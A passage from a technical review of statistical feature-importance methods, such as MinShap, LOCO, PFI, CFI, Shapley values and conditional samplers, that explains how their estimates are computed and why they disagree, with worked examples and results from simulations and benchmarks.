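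Zheng and Raskutti tested this on four simulated models with 20 features and 3,000 cases each. MinShap selected features more accurately than LOCO, which tended to include irrelevant ones. The sets MinShap selected were also more consistent between repetitions, with an average overlap of 0.78 to 0.98, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO. Running LOCO on many subsamples and keeping the features it chose most often removed most of the difference, but took much longer.

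MinShap can also discard useful features. On California house prices, a random forest using the three features that MinShap usually selected had a mean squared error of 0.346. With the seven that LOCO selected, the error was 0.320.

Interactions cause a more basic failure because they violate null monotonicity. In the small example, X3 has a pure effect of 0 on the squared error, so its MinShap score is 0 despite its full effect of 1. In the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues described earlier, MinShap gave every feature a score of zero when the outcome depended on products of pairs or products of signs, and also when each relevant feature had a close copy. In that last case, the relevant features' true contributions were small but positive, and taking the minimum of noisy estimates reduced their scores to zero.

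Null monotonicity can fail even if the outcome does not cause any feature and no effects cancel by coincidence, although Zheng and Raskutti argue that these assumptions are enough. Suppose the outcome depends on an unmeasured cause U, and X2 depends on both U and an independent feature X3. X3 alone is unrelated to the outcome, but once x2 is known, x3 helps to work out how much of x2 came from U. X3 therefore has a positive full effect and a MinShap score of zero.

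The method also misses more features when the sample is small or many features matter. With 1,000 cases instead of 3,000, checking more orders excluded more of the irrelevant features but also more of the relevant ones. For these situations, Zheng and Raskutti suggest keeping a feature if it contributes in most of the orders instead of all of them.

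## How are the measures estimated, and how can estimation change their meaning?

Analysts can't calculate expectations for a real model from a formula, so they estimate them with sample averages. This is simple for marginal masking, but conditional masking also requires approximating an unknown distribution. A crude approximation can turn a conditional measure into something close to a marginal one.

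### One table for marginal masking

Given N rows of data, the analyst pairs one feature's value from each row with the remaining features from every row, runs the model on all N² combinations, and puts the predictions in a table.

Here is the table for X3 in the small example, F(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x3, with three rows of data. Row A has x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, row B has x1 = 1 and x3 = −1, and row C has x1 = −2 and x3 = 0.

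| | Others from A | Others from B | Others from C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 from A | 3 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| x3 from B | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| x3 from C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | −4 | 0 |

The diagonal contains the real predictions 3, 1 and −4, which average 0. For case A, the row average is 0, which is the masked model's output when only x3 is known, so the pure effect is 0 − 0 = 0. The column average is 2, which is the output when everything except x3 is known, so the full effect is 3 − 2 = 1. Both effects match the exact values found earlier.

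Herbinger and colleagues use this symmetry to get both effects from one table per feature. With 1,000 rows and 30 features, the tables require 30 million predictions, which took less than 10 seconds for the simple models they timed. Memory also grows with the square of the number of rows, so they use samples of 1,000 to 2,000 rows to find their regions.

The same table gives the risk-based measures if the analyst compares the row and column averages with the true outcomes. If she instead compares every entry in a column with that case's outcome and averages the losses, she gets PFI. An ordinary shuffle uses only one entry from each column, so it takes much less computation but gives a noisier estimate.

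With 30 features, exact Shapley values require evaluating the value function on more than a billion sets of features, compared with 62 for pure and full effects. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values from random orders of the features. In xplainfi, the R package that Burk and colleagues describe, 50 random orders of 30 features require 1,501 sets. Choosing orders at random adds a source of error that pure and full effects don't have.

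### Redrawing one feature given the others

CFI and the full conditional effect need new values of a feature that fit the case's other features. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, produce them by shuffling residuals:

1. Train a regression to predict the feature from all the others.
2. Subtract the predicted value from the actual value in each case, which leaves a residual.
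3. Shuffle the residuals across cases.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the predicted value for its new case.

In the small example, the regression predicts X1 as 0.8·x2, so a case with x2 = 1 has a predicted X1 of 0.8. If we add a residual of −0.5 from another case, its new x1 is 0.3.

Chamma and colleagues wanted to avoid a false positive that ordinary shuffling produces. Suppose the outcome is x2 plus noise, and X1 has a correlation of 0.8 with X2 but adds nothing to the outcome. A model fitted to limited data might be 0.1·x1 + 0.92·x2. Shuffling X1 then raises the expected squared error by 2 × 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.0128. More test data would make the estimate of this increase more precise but would not remove it, because it comes from errors in the fitted coefficients. Shuffling the residuals instead gives an expected increase of zero.

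According to *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026), this procedure draws from the right distribution only if the feature equals some function of the others plus noise that is independent of them, as it does when all the features are jointly normal. The procedure fails if the spread of the noise varies with the other features. For example, if incomes vary more among older people, a 20-year-old can receive a 60-year-old's residual and end up with an implausible income. The procedure can also give a yes-or-no feature a value such as 0.37. Chamma and colleagues' alternative is to train a random forest to predict the feature and draw new values from cases in the same leaf, the group of cases at the end of a tree's branch.

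### Adversarial random forests

A generative model learns the joint distribution of the features and can produce new values from it. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) uses one made of decision trees. The training algorithm first shuffles each column separately, which creates fake rows with no dependence between features. A random forest then learns to distinguish the real rows from the fake ones, and its splits capture the dependence that the fake rows lack. The algorithm generates better fake rows from the forest's leaves and trains a new forest on them and the real rows, repeating this until the forest can no longer distinguish the two.

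At that point, the features are roughly independent within each leaf, so a separate distribution for each feature in each leaf is enough. To redraw a feature, the algorithm picks a leaf at random, with higher probability for leaves that better fit the case's known values, and draws a value from that leaf's distribution for the feature. It can condition on any set of features without being retrained.

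The minimum leaf size affects what the score measures. With very small leaves, the new values are close to the original ones, so even important features get low scores. With large leaves, much of the dependence between features is lost, and a single leaf containing all the data would give PFI. Blesch and colleagues present this as a way to move smoothly between conditional and marginal importance, but readers can't interpret a reported "conditional" score without knowing the leaf size.

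The method was tested on 10,000 simulated data sets with 1,000 cases each. With a minimum leaf size of 20, a 5% significance test wrongly detected an effect about 5% of the time for a feature that had none. Larger leaves raised this rate slightly above 5%, while very small ones lowered it and made real effects harder to detect.

They also compared the method with knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features that must satisfy stricter conditions than ordinary conditional draws. On data with both numerical and categorical features, the forest performed about as well as knockoffs designed for such data. Averaging over 20 draws instead of one helped both methods detect real effects, especially in small samples, and the forest produced 20 draws much faster. Knockoffs that treated the categories as normally distributed numbers detected an important categorical feature only in very large samples.

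The xplainfi package offers both of these samplers and two others. Its Gaussian sampler is fast but assumes normal distributions and can't handle categorical features. Conditional inference trees and adversarial forests can both handle them, though adversarial forests take longer to run. Two analysts who choose different samplers can get different CFI scores for the same model and data.

### Why the pure conditional effect is harder to sample

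To estimate the pure conditional effect of one feature by sampling, the analyst must draw all the other features given that one. With 30 features, this requires a model of the joint distribution of 29 features instead of the distribution of one. The drawn values must be consistent with the known feature and with each other. An adversarial forest can do this because it models all the features together, but small errors in many relationships can add up.

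Regression avoids the sampling. A regression trained with squared error learns the average of its target for given inputs, so the analyst can train one to predict F(x), instead of the outcome, from the known features. For the pure effect, the regression has only one input, so a smooth curve through a plot of F(x) against that feature is enough. The full effect is harder to estimate this way because its regression has 29 inputs.

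Herbinger and colleagues use a simpler approximation that reuses the table of pairings. To estimate the pure effect, they divide the feature's range into bins and average only over pairs of rows in the same bin. For the full effect, the bins are the leaves of a tree trained to predict the feature from the others. As the bins get wider, both estimates move towards marginal masking.

### How the estimators compared

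*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) compared samplers and regressions on real data. The comparison included TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial data sets. TabPFN takes a table of training data as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, so it can replace thousands of separate regressions.

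The masked model's exact output is unknown for real data. The researchers therefore measured the average squared difference between the model's prediction and each estimate of that output, over all sets of known features. A lower score is better, but even a perfect estimate doesn't score zero, because the hidden features affect the prediction.

| Data set | Average correlation | Marginal masking | Neural-network sampler | Random forest regressions | Best TabPFN regressions |
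|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 features | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.182 | 1.239 | 1.135 |
| Diabetes, 10 features | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Wine, 11 features | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult income, 14 features | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

Exact conditional masking achieves the lowest possible score by definition, so this test is unfair to marginal masking. It is more useful for comparing the conditional estimators. On the wine data, where the model being explained was a random forest, forest regressions did best. Olsen and Christensen recommend choosing a regression that resembles the model. In their simulation with normally distributed features, samplers that assumed normality did best, but these samplers did much worse when the researchers changed the distribution.

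The neural-network sampler took about 12 hours on a version of the abalone data with eight features, and TabPFN took about four minutes, but only TabPFN ran on a graphics processor. The scores cover feature sets of every size, so they don't show which estimator is best for pure or full effects alone.

### Retraining instead of masking

LOCO and its one-feature counterpart, leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI), train new models instead of masking features. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses "conditional" and "marginal" importance for the values that LOCO and LOCI, respectively, would give with the best possible models. In this report's terms, these are the full and pure effects, both under conditional masking.

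For squared loss, retraining agrees with conditional masking if F predicts the average outcome given all the features. Averaging F over the hidden features, given the known ones, then gives the average outcome given the known features, which is also what the best retrained model predicts. In the small example, both approaches give X1 its full effect of 1.8.

They can disagree when either model is imperfect. Suppose the outcome is x1 + x2, the features are independent and standard normal, and the fitted model is x1 + 0.5·x2, with an error of 0.25. A third feature, X3, is pure noise that the model ignores. If the retrained models are perfect, the scores are:

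| Feature | Full effect by masking | LOCO |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| X3 | 0 | −0.25 |

The model trained without X3 also corrects the slope of X2, so LOCO gives X3 a negative score for an improvement unrelated to X3. LOCO and LOCI therefore describe the data and the learning method as well as the fitted model. An analyst deciding whether a measurement is worth collecting may prefer this, since she would retrain the model anyway if she dropped the measurement.

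Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that shuffling residuals is also more reliable than LOCO for recognising a feature that adds nothing to the others. Redrawing such a feature leaves the expected loss unchanged if either the model ignores the feature or the sampler is accurate. They call this property double robustness, because either condition is enough. LOCO instead relies on the errors of two separately trained models cancelling. In a linear model with normal features, ten times as much training data reduces LOCO's average error for such a feature about tenfold, and that of residual shuffling about a hundredfold. This advantage does not extend to measuring the importance of useful features.

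### Confidence intervals and the problem at zero

A standard 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average change in loss over the test cases. It works if the random error in the average is roughly normal, but it can fail when the true importance is zero.

Under squared loss, an importance score behaves like the square of an estimated coefficient. Suppose the true coefficient is μ and the estimate is μ + e, where e is a small normal error. The square is

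μ² + 2μ·e + e².

If μ is not zero, the middle term dominates the error, which is then roughly normal. If μ is zero, only e² remains, which is never negative. The standard error then also shrinks towards zero, so small errors left over from training the model or the sampler can look significant.

Chamma and colleagues proposed a test based on the normal distribution, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that it overlooks this problem. In practice, a fitted model usually makes some use of a useless feature, so the changes in loss are not all zero. This may be why the similar test used by Blesch and colleagues had the right error rate in simulations.

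One correction for LOCO evaluates the two models on separate data, but it missed many important features in simulations by Reyero Lobo and colleagues. Another adds a small amount to the standard error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that a smaller addition is enough for residual shuffling in a linear model, because when the true importance is zero, its error shrinks faster than LOCO's.

They also propose a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes in loss and checks whether increases outweigh decreases. Its false positive rate exceeds the chosen level by at most the distance between the estimated and true conditional distributions. On breast cancer data with an added useless feature, enlarging the standard error led to no discoveries, while the Wilcoxon test found important features and still controlled false positives.

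The Wilcoxon test requires cases held out from training. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) removes this requirement by comparing two redrawn copies of the feature instead of one copy and the original. The method draws the first copy given the other features, and the second given the other features and the outcome. If the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, both copies have the same distribution, so neither should give a lower loss on average. If it does, the second copy contains information about the outcome that the first lacks.

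For example, let the outcome be x1 plus noise with variance 1, and let F(x) = x1. The expected loss is 3 with the first copy and 1 with the second, and the difference of 2 is the CFI of X1. The test's exact guarantee assumes the analyst knows the feature's average given the other features, both with and without the outcome. With estimated averages, the guarantee is approximate.

### Intervals for Shapley values

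Covert and colleagues built intervals for SAGE from how much the estimates vary between random orders of the features. Xplainfi omits these intervals because Burk and colleagues consider it unclear how often they contain the true value. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) develops intervals for a conditional version that treats the model's own predictions as the outcomes. This version is therefore a variance-based measure in this report's terms, although Gnasso calls it loss-based.

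To remove the bias that comes from averaging only a limited number of draws before computing the loss, Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, calculates the prediction error for each half, and multiplies the two errors. The random noise in one error is independent of the noise in the other, so the product is correct on average.

In simulations with 500 cases, the nominal 95% intervals had these success rates:

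| Setting | Share of intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|
| Independent features | 91–96% |
| Two features with a correlation of 0.9 | 73% and 68% |
| Two features whose dependence the sampler modelled wrongly | 80% and 88% |

In the last two rows, the rates are for the two affected features. More data did not solve the problem when features were highly correlated, so Gnasso recommends scoring such features as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling.

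The mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover the case where the true importance is zero. Gnasso reports a 5% false positive rate in that case, but this is based on four detections in 80 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 12%.

Whether a feature tests as significant also depends on the kind of masking. When the model was 2·x1 + x3 and X2 had a correlation of 0.8 with X1, the conditional test detected X2 in all 60 runs, while the marginal test detected it in 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance.

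### Testing a learning method, and averaging models

All these intervals treat the model as fixed or as an estimate of the best possible one. To study a learning method instead, an analyst can train models on many random splits of the data and compare their scores. The splits share most of their training cases, so an ordinary t-test understates the uncertainty. Xplainfi includes a correction for this overlap by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, which users can apply to all the package's importance methods, including SAGE. With 25 splits that each use 90% of the data for training, the correction nearly doubles the standard error.

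If the models give different scores, the analyst can average the scores, or average the models' predictions and explain the combined model. Paillard and colleagues show that averaging scores reduces random variation but keeps the bias from each model's mistakes, while averaging predictions can cancel those mistakes.

Suppose the outcome is x1 plus noise, and two models predict x1 + 0.5·z and x1 − 0.5·z, where z is independent noise. The full effects of z are:

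| Measure | Each model | Average of the scores | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Variance-based | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The combined model describes the data better, since z is unrelated to the outcome. But if a company uses the first model, its predictions depend on z, and an explanation of the combined model would not show this.

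## How much do the measures disagree in practice, and why?

The same feature can rank among the most important in a model by one measure and have no importance by another. Herbinger and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model to predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features, including whether the day was a working day. The model was accurate, with a typical error of 43 rentals on test data where rentals had a standard deviation of 181. PFI ranked the working-day feature second, while CFI gave it no importance. The model relies on this feature, so shuffling it makes the predictions much worse. But the day of the week and the holiday calendar together determine whether a day is a working day, so redrawing the feature given the others leaves its value unchanged.

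### Two sources of disagreement

Exact measures of the same behaviour of the same model differ for only the two reasons given earlier: joint terms separate pure effects from full ones, and dependence between features separates marginal effects from conditional ones. An earlier example from Herbinger and colleagues shows both. The model is

F(x) = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4.

X1 is standard normal, and X2 and X3 are each equally likely to be −1 or 1. These three features are independent. X4 is normally distributed around X3 with variance 1. The average prediction is 0, and the local effects are:

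| Feature | Pure marginal | Full marginal | Pure conditional | Full conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 3·x1·x2 | 0 | 3·x1·x2 |
| X2 | 0 | 3·x1·x2 | 0 | 3·x1·x2 |
| X3 | x3 | x3 | 3·x3 | x3 − tanh(x4) |
| X4 | 2·x4 | 2·x4 | 2·x4 + tanh(x4) | 2·(x4 − x3) |

For X1 and X2, the kind of masking makes no difference, but the pure effect misses the whole interaction. For X3 and X4, the pure and full marginal effects agree, and the disagreement appears only under conditional masking. Someone who knows x3 expects X4 to equal x3, which adds 2·x3 to the pure conditional effect of X3. The tanh(x4) in the row for X4 is, as before, the average of X3 given x4. (Herbinger and colleagues list 2·x4 + tanh(x4) as the full conditional effect of X4 too, but their definition of a full effect gives 2·(x4 − x3).)

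Both disagreements disappear in some parts of the data. The pure and full effects of X1 agree among cases where x2 is 1. Among cases where x3 is 1, there is nothing left to infer about X3, and all four measures give X4 an effect of 2·(x4 − 1). Splitting the data by both x2 and x3 gives four regions where all the measures agree about every feature.

Herbinger and colleagues also prove that, for independent features, the average squared gap between full and pure local effects, summed over the features, equals the total gap between the full and pure variance-based effects. For the term 3·x1·x2 alone, both totals are 18, with 9 from each feature. Regions where ICE curves are closer to the partial dependence plot therefore also have total Sobol' indices closer to the first-order ones, before division by the variance. With dependent features, the two totals can differ.

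Correlation alone can produce a joint term, and so a gap between pure and full risk-based effects, even under marginal masking and without an interaction in the model. For example, in the perfect model x1 + x2, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8, the local pure and full effects of X1 under marginal masking are equal, but its risk-based effects are 2.6 and 1. Revealing x1 first removes more error than revealing it last because the errors from masking x1 and x2 tend to have the same sign, so they add up when both features are masked.

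### Searching for regions where two measures agree

GRANITE, the algorithm that Herbinger and colleagues developed, searches for such regions in real data. The analyst first picks two measures that differ in only one respect, such as PFI and CFI. The algorithm then grows a decision tree:

1. It starts with all the data as one region.
2. For each feature, it tries about 40 places to cut the region in two.
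3. For each cut, it recomputes both measures on each side, drawing hidden values only from rows on that side, and adds up the gaps over all the features.
4. It keeps the cut that leaves the smallest total gap and repeats the search on each side.

By default, every region must contain at least 20 rows. The algorithm also applies a small penalty for each region and undoes cuts that reduce the gap by less than the penalty. The search does not need to run the model again, because the tables of paired rows described earlier contain all the predictions.

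Six older methods are special cases. Five of them search for regions with few interactions, and one, transformation trees, searches for regions where features are nearly independent.

### How much disagreement remains for bicycle rentals

Herbinger and colleagues ran the search on the hourly rental data for three types of model. They found the regions on training data, measured the gaps on test data, and averaged the results over five random seeds. A tree of depth 1 has two regions, and a tree of depth 3 has up to eight. The table shows the percentage of the original disagreement that remained:

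| Measures compared | Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and partial dependence | Boosted trees | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| | Neural network | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| | Random forest | 30 | 11 | 4 |
| PFI and pure risk-based effect | Boosted trees | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| | Neural network | 36 | 12 | 3 |
| | Random forest | 41 | 15 | 4 |
| M plot and partial dependence | Boosted trees | 36 | 16 | 11 |
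| | Neural network | 37 | 15 | 11 |
| | Random forest | 37 | 18 | 16 |
| PFI and CFI | Boosted trees | 26 | 6 | 3 |
| | Neural network | 21 | 9 | 2 |
| | Random forest | 22 | 10 | 5 |

A single cut removed more than half of the disagreement in every row. The three types of model gave similar results, which suggests that the disagreement reflects patterns in the rental data more than the quirks of one learning method. M plots and partial dependence plots were the hardest to reconcile. In the boosted-tree model, they differed most at very low and very high temperatures and humidity, and cuts on hour and temperature brought them close together.

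The algorithm split the data into three regions by working day and hour to align the ICE curves with the partial dependence plots. Every curve was flat in the region covering the early hours of working days. Plots for the whole data set did not show this because they average over all hours.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, splitting the data reduces the gap even when the model has no natural regions. Suppose F(x) = x1·x2, with independent features uniform between −1 and 1. Halving a region along either feature divides that feature's variance by four, and the average squared gap between the full and pure marginal effects falls by the same factor. Splitting to depths 1, 2 and 3 therefore leaves 25%, 6% and 1.6% of the original gap, a steeper fall than for the bicycle data, although this model changes smoothly everywhere.

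The second reason is that splitting the data can make the measures agree by removing the effect in question. After the algorithm split the rental data on working day, PFI and CFI both gave that feature no importance, because it no longer varied within a region. Herbinger and colleagues point out that the feature still matters globally, since the model behaves differently on working and non-working days. Agreement within the regions therefore doesn't settle whether the feature's original importance was high or zero.

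### What a regional explanation leaves out

Herbinger and colleagues say their method works best when effects change abruptly, and the analyst may need many regions when they change smoothly. They saw this with a neural network that used the angles of eight joints to predict how far the tip of a simulated robot arm was from a target. Aligning the pure and full effects took eight regions, which meant reading 64 curves instead of eight.

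One remedy is to allow interactions between pairs of features. When the researchers tried to remove only interactions among three or more joints, four regions were enough. The interaction between two of the joints had opposite signs in two of these regions, so it must have depended on at least one other joint. However, the analyst then has to read plots of pairs of features instead of single curves.

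A regional effect also has a different reference point from a global one, because each region has its own average. In the model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, the pure marginal effect of X4 for a case with x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 is 2 over the whole data set. Within the region where x3 is 1, the effect is 0, because the average value of X4 there is 1. The two effects are not interchangeable, and an analyst comparing effects across regions has to account for the different averages.

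Rankings can change for the same reason. In data on 442 diabetes patients, body measurements (body mass index and blood pressure) had slightly more influence than laboratory results overall. Among patients with a low body mass index, laboratory results had by far the most influence and body measurements the least. This might be a medical pattern, but body mass index also varies less within this group, so its share of the variance would tend to fall anyway.

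### House prices and tumours

The choice between pure and full effects can decide whether an analyst notices a feature at all. For the California house prices mentioned earlier, Fumagalli and colleagues computed variance-based effects with marginal masking for a boosted-tree model. Median income had a strong full effect, but someone who looked only at the pure effects would conclude that the model hardly used it. Latitude and longitude each had a strong pure effect, but their joint term was negative, which Fumagalli and colleagues interpret as overlap between the two.

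Raskutti and colleagues found a similar division among methods applied to tumour data. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the methods' scores varied. One direction, accounting for 13.8% of the variation, seemed to separate methods that respond to changes in the model's output from methods that test whether a feature adds information to the others. The protein beta-catenin scored highly on integrated gradients, and the predicted probabilities switched quickly between 0 and 1 as its level changed, but the knockoff method did not detect that it added anything to the other features. A microRNA showed the opposite pattern, with a fairly flat partial dependence plot but high scores from knockoffs and the lasso. Both features could be worth studying in the laboratory, for different reasons.

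### Separating interactions from dependence

Under conditional masking, interactions and dependence both contribute to the gap between pure and full effects, and they can cancel each other out. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) shows how to measure the two contributions separately. Its method, DIP, applies to the best possible model under squared loss.

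Let g be the closest approximation to F that never combines feature i with the other features:

g(x) = g_i(x_i) + g_−i(x_−i).

The remainder, h = F − g, is the part of the model that needs feature i and the others together. The decomposition is then

full effect = pure effect + Var(h) − D,

where

D = Var(E[g_i | X_−i]) + Var(E[g_−i | X_i]) + 2·Cov(g_i, g_−i).

Var(h), the contribution of interactions, is never negative. D is the contribution of dependence. Its first two terms measure how well each part of g can be predicted from the features in the other part, and the third measures whether the two parts rise and fall together. D is zero if feature i is independent of the others.

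In the small example, F(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x3 with a correlation of 0.8 between X1 and X2, the decomposition gives:

| Feature | Pure effect | Interaction, Var(h) | Dependence, D | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 4 | 0.36 | 2.56 | 1.8 |
| X2 | 2.56 | 0 | 2.56 | 0 |
| X3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last columns are the conditional risk-based effects given earlier. Dependence removes all of X2's pure effect, and X3's full effect comes entirely from an interaction. X1 and X3 interact only through the term x1·x3, yet the interaction part is 0.36 for X1 and 1 for X3. When the method isolates X1, the rest of the model can still combine x2 with x3, and 0.8·x2·x3 reproduces much of x1·x3. A feature's interaction part therefore depends on which substitutes for it are in the data.

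The method also explains why the pure and full effects were equal in the earlier example, x1 + x2 + √6·x1·x2 with a correlation of 0.5. The interaction adds 26% of the total variance to the full effect, and dependence subtracts the same amount. König and colleagues prove with further examples that even the values of all possible sets of features are not enough to separate interaction from dependence, so the analyst also has to fit the additive approximation g. Each feature therefore requires three extra models: one with the feature alone, one with all the others, and g.

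D can be negative, and dependence then makes the full effect larger than the pure effect. In an example from König and colleagues, students get 4 points for doing their homework and 2 for attending a review session. Half the students do the homework and half attend the session, but those who do the homework usually skip the session. Students average 3 points whether or not they attend, so attendance has a pure effect of 0. Once we know who did the homework, attendance explains an additional variance of 0.75, even though the model has no interaction.

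In a model predicting the quality ratings of about 6,500 wines from chemical measurements, residual sugar had one of the highest LOCO scores but predicted little by itself. Its correlation with quality was −0.03 overall but averaged 0.17 among wines of similar density. Sugar makes wine denser, and denser wines tended to get lower ratings, which hid the positive relationship. Citric acid, which shared most of its information with volatile acidity, was one of the best single predictors but looked irrelevant under LOCO.

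König and colleagues also studied California house prices, and their result for income looks like the opposite of the one from Fumagalli and colleagues. Income was a useful predictor by itself but had a low LOCO score, because the other features could replace it. Both results can be true, because a feature can matter only in combination with others under marginal masking but mostly alone under conditional masking. In the earlier model x1·x2 with correlated features, X1 had a full variance-based effect but no pure one under marginal masking, while its pure effect was larger than its full effect under conditional masking. Masking may not fully explain the difference for income, though, since the two studies also used different models, and König and colleagues measured the variance explained in actual prices instead of the variance of predictions.

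### Does the learning method matter?

Analysts who agree on what to measure can still get different answers if their models have learned different things. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, published in November 2026, tested this on simulated data for which the exact importance of every feature was known. It compared two pre-trained networks, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three boosted-tree programs and an elastic net. The 48 simulation settings, with 50 data sets each, varied in sample size, number of features, correlation between features and shape of the relationship.

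The study treats pure effects, full effects and Shapley values as separate targets, because even their exact values disagree. In one of its examples, the outcome is z·w plus noise, where Z and W are independent and standard normal, and Q is a stand-in for Z. If Q has a correlation of 0.8 with Z, the exact conditional values are:

| Feature | Pure effect | Shapley value | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
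| Z | 0 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| W | 0 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

An estimate that gives Q some credit is therefore correct for the Shapley value and wrong for the other two.

The pre-trained networks had the clearest advantage for pure effects, which the study estimated by training a model on each feature alone. When the relationship was curved and each method had to pick out the features with non-zero effects, the networks got 94% and 91% of them right, compared with 77–85% for the boosted trees. Part of this advantage may arise because the boosted trees kept the settings chosen for the full set of features, including the number of trees, which can make a model with one feature overfit badly. When the outcome depended only on products of features, every true pure effect was zero, but the sizes of the boosted trees' estimates added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome.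 The two networks' estimates added up to 0.07 and 0.32 times the variance.

For full effects, which the study estimated with LOCO, the networks also ranked the features somewhat better. When the relationships were curved, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.81–0.82 with the correct rankings, compared with 0.74–0.78 for the boosted trees. For Shapley values, neither group had a consistent advantage. The elastic net did well when the relationship was linear but poorly when it was curved or consisted of products, because it can't represent either kind.

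More accurate predictions did not always lead to more accurate importance scores. For outcomes that depended only on products, the networks' avoidable prediction error averaged 22% and 27% of the outcome's variance, compared with 40–55% for the boosted trees. But in the setting with 1,000 cases, 50 features and correlations of 0.9, the networks identified only 67% and 57% of the features with a non-zero full effect, while the boosted trees averaged 75%. The study used only normally distributed features and gave SAGE their true conditional distributions, so the error rates could be higher on real data.
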